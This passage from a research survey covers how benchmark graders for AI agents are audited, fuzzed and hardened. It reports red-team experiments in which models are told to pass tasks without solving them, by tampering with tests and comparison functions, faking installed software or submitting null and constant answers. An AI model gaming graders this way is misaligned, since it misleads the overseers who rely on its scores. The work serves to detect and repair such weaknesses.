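| Execution confirmed | 36 |

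Of the other 34 executed findings, 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the team's environment. Two were wrong, and one test failed to run.

The refuter could reject a finding on six grounds: the auditor had misread the code, the code was unreachable, another check would intervene first, the behavior was intended, the numbers were invented, or the severity was overstated. Of the 565 rejections, which seem to include the eight findings with bad citations, 83% were for intended behavior or overstated severity, and only 4% were for invented numbers or misread code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the auditor tends to exaggerate rather than fabricate.

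The two most common grounds for rejecting a finding are also the riskiest. A model in training can exploit a weak check even if the designer intended it, and a finding that overstates severity may still describe a real defect. The refuter also had to judge the designer's intentions without seeing the instruction. The team executed only the findings that survived, so the number of real defects among the rejected ones is unknown.

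The 158 surviving findings divide as follows:

| Defect | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too lenient | 91 | 58% |
| Too strict | 29 | 18% |
| Omits a check that the task requires | 19 | 12% |
| Crashes or has undefined behavior | 14 | 9% |
| Inconsistent or nondeterministic | 5 | 3% |

An omitted check usually makes a grader lenient too, so about 70% of the surviving findings probably concern leniency. For example, the grader for a task on the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, checks none of the quantities that physics requires to stay fixed.

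Of the 38 findings that execution clearly confirmed or refuted, 36 (95%) were right. This is the accuracy of the auditor and refuter together, on findings that someone could turn into a submission. The auditor alone is probably much less accurate.

As a control, the team ran the auditor on one correct grader and one with a planted defect. It reported nothing on the first and found the defect in the second. So the auditor does not report defects in every grader, but two graders are too few to estimate its error rate.

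### 27 defective tasks or 62?

If only confirmed findings count, 27 of the 82 tasks (33%) have a defective grader. Adding the surviving findings that nobody executed raises the number to 62 (76%).

The lower figure means that at least a third of these graders accept some wrong submission or reject some correct one, and the team has run an example for each. The true share is probably higher, because many of the tests were inconclusive.

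The higher figure, 62, counts tasks for which one model reported a defect and another failed to refute it. If the unexecuted findings were as accurate as the 38 that were settled by execution, most of the extra 35 tasks would have real defects. The unexecuted findings may be less accurate, because a defect that is easy to demonstrate is probably also easy to describe correctly. The true number of defective tasks could also be higher than 62, since the auditor may have missed defects and the refuter may have rejected real ones.

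Neither figure measures how much an agent could gain from the defects, because a grader that misjudges one unusual submission counts the same as one that accepts almost anything. Zhang and colleagues do not say who wrote the graders, so neither figure can be taken as a defect rate for model-written code.

### Other auditing systems

Four other systems use language models to audit graders. BenchJack, which appeared in earlier sections, is from Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley, and BenchGuard is from Tu and colleagues. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), from a different team, presents Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA). *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) presents the fourth system.

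| System | What it reads | What confirms a finding | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchJack | The benchmark's code, task files and container setup | A working attack on each benchmark | None for individual flaws |
| BenchGuard | Instruction, reference solution, grader and environment | The benchmark's authors, or a match with experts' revisions | The best model missed 46% of the experts' issues |
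| ABA | Task files and tests, sometimes with records of agents' runs | Human reviewers, or a match with maintainers' repairs | 9% of sampled major issues were wrong, and another 18% only partly right |
| SpecGuard | The task description and code, and separately the tests | A computer-checked proof, or running a specification | 6.0% false alarms, 8.1% misses |

The error rates are not comparable, because each system faced different tasks and a different standard of correctness.

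BenchJack's agent records the location, severity and affected tasks for each flaw it finds. It tests the flaws only through its attack, because Wang and colleagues consider scores much easier to verify than findings. A near-perfect score without solving the tasks proves that the flaws used in the attack are real, but it does not confirm the rest of the 219 flaws.

BenchGuard gives a model all four parts of a task in one long prompt. Tu and colleagues tested it on 50 tasks from the bioinformatics benchmark BixBench. Experts had independently revised 17 of those tasks, fixing 24 issues. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of the 24 exactly, and five models together identified 20. Another model judged which findings matched the experts' fixes. When two other models were each used as the judge instead, the five-model total was 19 or 17.

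These results provide little evidence about bugs in grading code, because 21 of the 24 issues were missing or ambiguous details in the question and the other three were errors in the reference solution. They are more relevant to unstated requirements, a common cause of false rejections.

The five models also produced 272 findings that matched none of the experts' revisions. Tu and colleagues sorted them in under an hour and judged 24 to be strong signs of a real contradiction. Those 24 describe only five distinct problems. In one, the grader removes the minus sign from answers. In another, the reference solution silently drops two samples, a problem that all five models noticed and the experts had not.

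ABA, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reported major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Wang and colleagues had people review 56 of these issues from 12 leading benchmarks, and the reviewers judged 73% correct and another 18% partly correct. Nobody has checked most of the issues behind the 25.7% figure, and the same is true of the 62 tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

Their comparison of two kinds of audit shows that reading alone misses some problems. On several benchmarks, the auditor worked once from the task files alone and once with records of agents' runs as well. Only about half of the major issues it reported with the records were also major issues in the audit without them. Ordinary variation between audits may explain some of the difference, but some problems appear only when the task is run, such as an environment that has changed since the task was written.

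### Proving that the tests contradict the task

SpecGuard uses language models to translate a task into formal logic, then has the proof checker Lean look for a contradiction. One agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a small program that computes the intended behavior. A second agent translates the tests, and a third connects the two translations. Lean then checks a proof of this statement:

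there is no program *f* such that Spec(*f*) and Tests(*f*) both hold

Spec(*f*) means that *f* behaves as the specification requires, and Tests(*f*) means that it passes the tests.

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 SWE-bench tasks with tests deliberately altered to contradict the description. They compared it with a judge that took the majority of five verdicts from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

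| | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on the original tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard has a much lower miss rate than the judge, which the paper emphasizes, because it often returns "inconclusive" where the judge wrongly clears the task. However, the judge found slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. Treating every inconclusive result as a warning would catch about 92% of the conflicts, but it would also hold back about 24% of the original tasks. That may be a good trade for a pipeline that can easily generate more tasks.

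SpecGuard produced a full proof for 51.1% of the altered tasks. A proof is reliable only if the translations behind it are faithful. The researchers examined 60 proofs by hand and judged the translations faithful in 52, weak in two and spurious in six. They also collected 22 naturally occurring conflicts from GitHub. SpecGuard flagged nine, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on the other 12.

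This method cannot find a lenient grader, because tests that check too little do not contradict anything. It could, however, flag the unstated month format in the monthly-totals task. The specification has to include some format, and if that were "January", the grader's test would fail and SpecGuard would report a conflict. The warning would be useful, but the claim that no program can satisfy both the instruction and the grader would be false, since a program that writes "2025-01" does.

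Something similar may have happened in the experiment. In some tasks, the altered test checked behavior that the description never specified, so the researchers consider "inconclusive" the right answer. SpecGuard still produced a proof of conflict in 32% of runs on such tests.

### Does a model overlook its own kind of mistake?

A model that misreads an instruction while writing a grader may misread it the same way while auditing one. SpecGuard used the same model for all three agents in each run. Hiding the tests from the agent that writes the specification keeps it from copying them, but the agents may still misread an instruction in the same way.

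Nobody seems to have tested directly whether models overlook the kinds of defects they write. A test would need graders written by several models, with defects confirmed by running the code. Every model would have to audit every grader, and the results would show whether each model misses more of the defects in its own graders than in the others'.

Different models appear to notice different problems. In the BixBench audit, only GPT-5.4 reported model judges that favored one way of solving a task. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 20 cases in which the grader ignored randomness in the results, while the two Gemini models reported none. These are counts of reports, not of confirmed defects. Using several models therefore helps, but requiring them to agree loses much of the benefit. At least one of the five models identified 20 of the experts' 24 issues, but only 11 were exactly identified by three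 or more.

Rajan's audit of training data provides a rough test of whether two copies of a model share blind spots. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 separately judged whether patches that had passed their tests were wrong. A fresh copy of Opus then reviewed 40 of them. It agreed with the first Opus review on 90% of the 40 and with Sonnet on 88%, a difference of one patch. If Opus had strong blind spots that Sonnet lacked, the two Opus reviews should have agreed noticeably more often than that. But both models come from Anthropic and may share blind spots, and they were judging patches, not graders.

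Rajan's reviewers also had fewer ways to make a mistake than Zhang and colleagues' auditor. They saw only patches that had already behaved differently from the reference when run, and they could dismiss a difference but not report a new one. This method prevents a model from inventing a defect, but it can find only defects that the chosen inputs expose.

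## What do deliberately wrong submissions reveal?

Running a grader on a deliberately wrong submission shows whether it accepts that submission, whereas reading its code can only raise a suspicion that it accepts bad work. These tests range from checks that take milliseconds and need no language model to hours-long runs in which several agents attack and repair the grader.

Six submissions to the monthly-totals grader expose most of its faults. The fourth column of the table shows results for the grader without its vacuous checks, and the fifth shows results when the grader also includes the repair for NaN, the special value for a missing or undefined number.

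| Submission | Should it pass? | Original grader | Vacuous checks repaired | NaN repaired too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve correct totals | Yes | pass | pass | pass |
| No file | No | pass | fail | fail |
| An empty table | No | pass | fail | fail |
| Twelve months, every total NaN | No | pass | pass | fail |
| Twelve months, one wrong total | No | fail | fail | fail |
| Twelve correct totals under "January", "February" and so on | Yes | fail | fail | fail |

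The original grader correctly grades only two of the six files, the correct one and the one with one wrong total. Unfortunately, those are the two a programmer would probably try first. No code change has fixed the last row, because the instruction doesn't specify how to name the months. Once the instruction specifies the format, "fail" is the correct verdict.

### Submissions with no work in them

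Grading a null submission takes one run of the grader. In an earlier example, a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on 146 airline and banking tasks from its successor, τ²-bench, whose graders have no stated author. In 24 of the tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state. The only other check is for required information in the agent's messages, and 23 of the 24 tasks require none, so doing nothing gets full marks on those 23. A fix would require evidence of work, such as a record of which request the agent refused and why.

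Model-written graders sometimes fail this test too. In the Veritas experiment, seven agent programs running GLM-5.2 wrote graders for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks. Depending on the program, the graders rejected the null submission on 64% to 94% of the tasks. The remaining tasks include some where the grader gave no verdict, which counts as an error here.

Zarov and colleagues recommend that trivial submissions, which contain slightly more than nothing, score about zero, and they enforce this with permanent tests. The tests use dummy submissions, called stubs, such as ones that always report success or always report failure. The team fixed graders that gave too much credit to constant or trivial answers in 16 of its 147 environments. In some machine-learning tasks, for example, the scale started so low that predicting the average for every case earned a high score. The team also fixed the reward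 design in 11 environments to address related problems, such as games in which passive play scored as well as active play.

Training logs can show the same defect without a stub. If many sessions have exactly the same final score, they probably all ended with the same constant answer.

### Small changes to a correct solution

Null and trivial submissions expose graders that accept almost anything. Finding narrower gaps requires a near-miss, which is a correct solution with one small change that makes it wrong. For example, the original grader accepts the correct monthly totals with December removed, because it loops over only the months in the submitted file. A test set also needs harmless variants, such as the same file with the months in another order, because otherwise a grader that rejects everything would look perfect.

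When the reference solution is a list of actions, Zhang and colleagues produce near-misses and harmless variants mechanically. They make a near-miss by dropping one action or moving one argument to a neighboring value, and a harmless variant by adding a lookup that changes nothing.

The test set can have gaps. To find them, the team deletes one check from the grader and looks for a submission whose verdict changes. In the fully repaired monthly-totals grader, deleting the line that requires each total to be a number changes none of the six verdicts in the table, so those submissions don't test that line. A seventh file with its totals written as text would reveal the deletion, because without the line the grader would crash on that file instead of rejecting it.

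This is one of five gates that Zhang and colleagues use to decide whether to rely on a task's official grader:

| Gate | Requirement | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The grader accepts the reference solution | A broken setup or an over-strict grader |
| 2 | The grader accepts some submissions and rejects others | A grader that always gives the same verdict |
| 3 | Some submission exposes the deletion of a check | Gaps in the test set |
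| 4 | A person resolves every unexpected verdict | Mislabeled submissions and real grader defects |
| 5 | Three runs give the same verdicts | Randomness in the grader or the task |

The team ran all five gates on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only gates 1, 2 and 4 on Terminal-Bench and TB-Science. The fourth gate takes the most labor, and the fifth is most useful for model judges. When the judge in MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, scored the same answers twice, it changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. It also gave less than full credit to the reference answer on 25 tasks.

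On τ²-bench, the official graders gave the right verdict on every prepared submission in 89 of the 146 tasks. In another 33 tasks, they rejected the null submission but accepted at least one near-miss. They caught an average of 53% of the near-misses for those 33 tasks, so an agent that skipped one required step would pass about half the time. In the remaining 24 tasks, the database check cannot detect inaction. No grader rejected a harmless variant, but those variants only added an extra lookup, which is about the mildest change possible.

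DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, has hand-written graders that Zhang and colleagues consider the strongest official ones they examined. The team removed one block of changes at a time from each reference patch, and in 36 of 106 tasks the grader still gave full marks to at least one of the reduced patches. They treat every reduced patch as incomplete because part of the reference patch is missing, but some blocks may contain only documentation or tidying, so a few of the 36 tasks may reflect harmless removals. Removing single lines instead raised the count to 50 tasks, but in at least 18 of those the line was a comment or documentation, and the team did not use that figure.

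### Why many accepted mutants are correct

A change to a correct solution does not always make it wrong. Suppose a script that computes monthly totals skips every order with an amount below zero. Changing "below zero" to "zero or below" leaves the totals the same, because orders of zero add nothing. Software testers call such a changed program an equivalent mutant, and a grader should accept it.

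On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, Zhang and colleagues altered the reference solution without considering what each task was about, for example by cutting its script short or flipping a comparison. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered submissions (33%), though this may not be their false-pass rate. Zhang and colleagues don't say who wrote the tests.

Counting all 44 accepted submissions as false passes would also be wrong. Fifteen had the same effect as the reference, because the cut had removed only a printed message, a redundant check or nothing at all. The team judged the other 29 by hand and found that 19 still met every requirement, which leaves ten false passes across six tasks. If the 89 rejected submissions were all wrong, the false-pass rate was about 10%, less than a third of the rate obtained by counting all 44. On 39 scientific tasks from TB-Science, the same process found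 five false passes among 46 accepted submissions.

Rajan limited this problem by altering the outputs of scientific tasks so that they were clearly wrong. A program that used no language model scaled the reference outputs, added noise, inserted NaN, shuffled rows or filled whole columns with a constant, producing 780 altered outputs for 40 tasks. Rajan does not state who or what wrote the graders, which accepted clearly wrong outputs in five tasks. One grader checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the location of every optimum was NaN. Rajan fixed four of the five graders. The fifth still accepts a map whose values are 1.34 times too large, and a specialist must decide how much error the method allows before it can be fixed.

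### Fuzzing with two graders

Fuzzing generates many submissions of known types instead of altering one solution at a time. In Ray's design, the grader under test and a stricter grader both judge every generated submission. A submission that the first accepts and the second rejects is a suspected false pass, and its type points to the missing check.

Ray tried this on deliberately faulty graders for mathematics, code and tool calls. A tool call is a JSON object that names a tool and its arguments, for example to schedule a meeting. The faulty grader checked only that the required fields existed. Ray then added one check at a time and ran each version on the same 500 wrong calls:

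| Latest check added | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields exist | 437 |
| Tool name is correct | 374 |
| Argument values are correct | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| Nothing outside the object | 0 |

Checking the values helped most, but the size of each improvement depends on how many calls of each type Ray generated. Duplicate fields matter because a JSON parser may silently discard one of two conflicting values before the grader can check it. The final zero shows only that the last version rejects these 500 calls.

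When a grader accepts no wrong submissions, it can also mean that the test itself didn't work. Ray ran 80 wrong tool calls through jsonschema, an existing open-source validator, and it accepted none. But it had also failed to parse any of them, so the result gives no evidence that it would catch a wrong value. Including a few correct calls would have exposed the problem, because the validator would presumably have rejected those too.

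A simple program that saw only the score searched for wrong responses that the mathematics grader would accept because of a planted fault. It found one within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in all of them. The program chose from a fixed pool of response templates, so a model that writes its own responses might need more tries. Still, the result suggests that keeping a grader's code secret is weak protection when an agent gets thousands of scored attempts.

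### Models as attackers

Fuzzing covers only the types of mistake its author thought of, but a language model can look for others. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. The models saw each task but not its grader's code.

Of the attempts, 4,848 passed. Another language model judged about a quarter of these to be honest solutions, which left 3,632 successful attacks on 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked 49 of the affected tasks by hand and agreed with the judge on all of them. Many tasks had several independent weaknesses. On one that asked for a virtual display, the models separately faked the installed software, the running process and the program that reports the screen's resolution, so fixing one weakness would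 have left the other two.

Of the 323 tasks, 238 come from SETA, an automatically generated collection, and the rest come from Terminal-Bench and related benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues describe benchmark graders as typically hand-written, and they do not report separate rates for hand-written and model-written graders.

Even the overall rate is uncertain. A later paper by Zeng and colleagues, including most of the same researchers, reports the same 3,632 attacks but counts 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860 (22%). For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rises from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. The two papers probably differ in how they count tasks that appear in more than one collection.

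The rate also depends on the attacker. Rajan compared attackers on the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks described earlier, where a hack is a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix. The attacking model received the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass, the first 30 lines of the reference fix and an instruction to write something else. The last column counts only differences on inputs that the bug report describes.

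| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a described input |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. The tests were the same throughout, so "57.8% of these tasks are hackable" means little without knowing who the attacker was and what it had access to. The third row is closer to training conditions, where an agent normally has no access to the reference. The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs only on inputs nobody mentioned may be a valid alternative.

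Attacks and mechanical changes find different defects. Zhang and colleagues dropped one added line from the reference patch in each of 131 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The official tests rejected every damaged patch, excluding two tasks with unstable verdicts. But Sonnet 5.5 found passing patches with different behavior in more than half of Rajan's sample. The reverse happened on TB-Science, where Rajan's altered outputs exposed five loose graders, but an attacking agent with an hour per task passed none of the 61 tasks it finished, including four of those five. Attackers look for ways to avoid doing the task, and being allowed an answer that is 34% too large doesn't help much with that.

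A task can be hackable even if few models cheat on it. With one attempt per setting, Sonnet 5.5 hacked nine of 112 DeepSWE tasks. Rajan also examined 1,344 patches from leading models that the benchmark's graders had accepted. Reviewing models confirmed only 12 of them (0.9%) as wrong, though the standard for confirming an error was strict, so the true number could be higher.

### Why each pass needs a comparison with the reference

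An attacker told to cheat sometimes solves the task instead. Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 of Rajan's 49 tasks, or 28.6%. On three of those 14, its only passing patches were copies of the reference fix with trivial differences in wording. Not counting those three as successes leaves 11 of 49, the 22.4% in the table.

When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) matched it, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when it could. Many bugs have a short fix, and the shortest patch that passes the tests may well be that fix. The model may also remember the fix from its training data. It sometimes described its own supposed attack as the true fix.

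Rajan therefore checks each passing patch in two steps. First, a text comparison removes copies. Then, for each remaining patch, a language model writes a small program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compares the results with those of the reference. Rajan runs the program twice on the reference and drops any input whose result varies. This check can miss a difference that none of its inputs triggers. The model calls for the checks cost $4.18, compared with $10.18 for three runs of the attacker.

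### Do repairs hold?

SWE-bench Pro's human maintainers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. When Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 23 of them.

Automated repair works better when it continues after the first patch. A single round of patches often failed when BenchJack, the benchmark-attacking program, was run again. Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley continued repairing the four benchmarks whose patches had held up best. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could hack fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and none in WebArena or OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Because BenchJack was used both to guide the repairs and to test them, a different attacker might still succeed.

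A repair loop that only blocks attacks can also reach zero by rejecting everything. The loop that Zhong and colleagues built therefore has three roles:

1. The hacker reads the grader's code and tries up to three times to pass without doing the task.
2. The fixer changes the grader to reject the successful attack.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver passes.

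The loop then repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

In their experiment on KernelBench, where agents must write fast programs for graphics chips, the researchers saved time by testing each repair on the reference solution instead of running a solver. The success rate of attacks fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. But the final grader also rejected every honest solution from both models. One repair had blocked the standard way of loading custom code, which the task's instructions demonstrate but the reference solution does not use. Relaxing two of the defenses brought honest pass rates back to 98% and 92%, and attacks still failed.

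The effect was smaller on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks with a real solver in the loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success fell from 39% to 17%, but its honest pass rate also fell, from 76% to 65%. Some tasks also can't be fixed by changing the grader. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, which looks the same as ordinary deletion from inside the container.

Zeng and colleagues improved the loop by starting with a separate container for grading and adding two more tests for each repair. A reviewing model rejects repairs that change what the task requires, and the new grader must accept a stored collection of honest solutions as well as a fresh one. A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did the attacking and repairing, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked the results. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

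| State of the graders | Attacks without the grader's code | Attacks with the grader's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9 | 99.3 | 93.1 |
| Separate container | 30.1 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| One repair, based on up to 15 attacks | 24.5 | 83.3 | 93.8 |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3 | 76.8 | 92.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1 | 72.9 | 91.8 |
| After up to 15 rounds | 12.1 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| After up to 15 rounds, without tests of the repairs | 7.5 | 57.5 | 71.2 |

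More than two thirds of the drop from 69.9% to 12.1% comes from moving the grading to a separate container. The rounds of repair then cut the remaining attacks by more than half, with little harm to honest work. One large repair based on many attacks did worse than two rounds of the loop, because a repair can introduce weaknesses that only a new attack exposes. On the Astropy task mentioned earlier, the hacker first tampered with the tests, then with the function that compared results, and then with that function's replacement.

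The last row shows why any report of this kind should include honest attempts. When the repairs weren't tested, attack rates were lower still, but about a fifth of the honest solutions that would otherwise have passed failed. Rajan's repair experiments showed that tests models write to block an attack often reject the reference solution too.

The repairs worked less well on the automatically generated tasks from SETA, where Opus 5's attack success rate fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 could still cheat in 63.1% of attempts by reading the grader's code. An agent in training usually cannot read that code, but it can learn much of what the code checks from the rewards for its own attempts.
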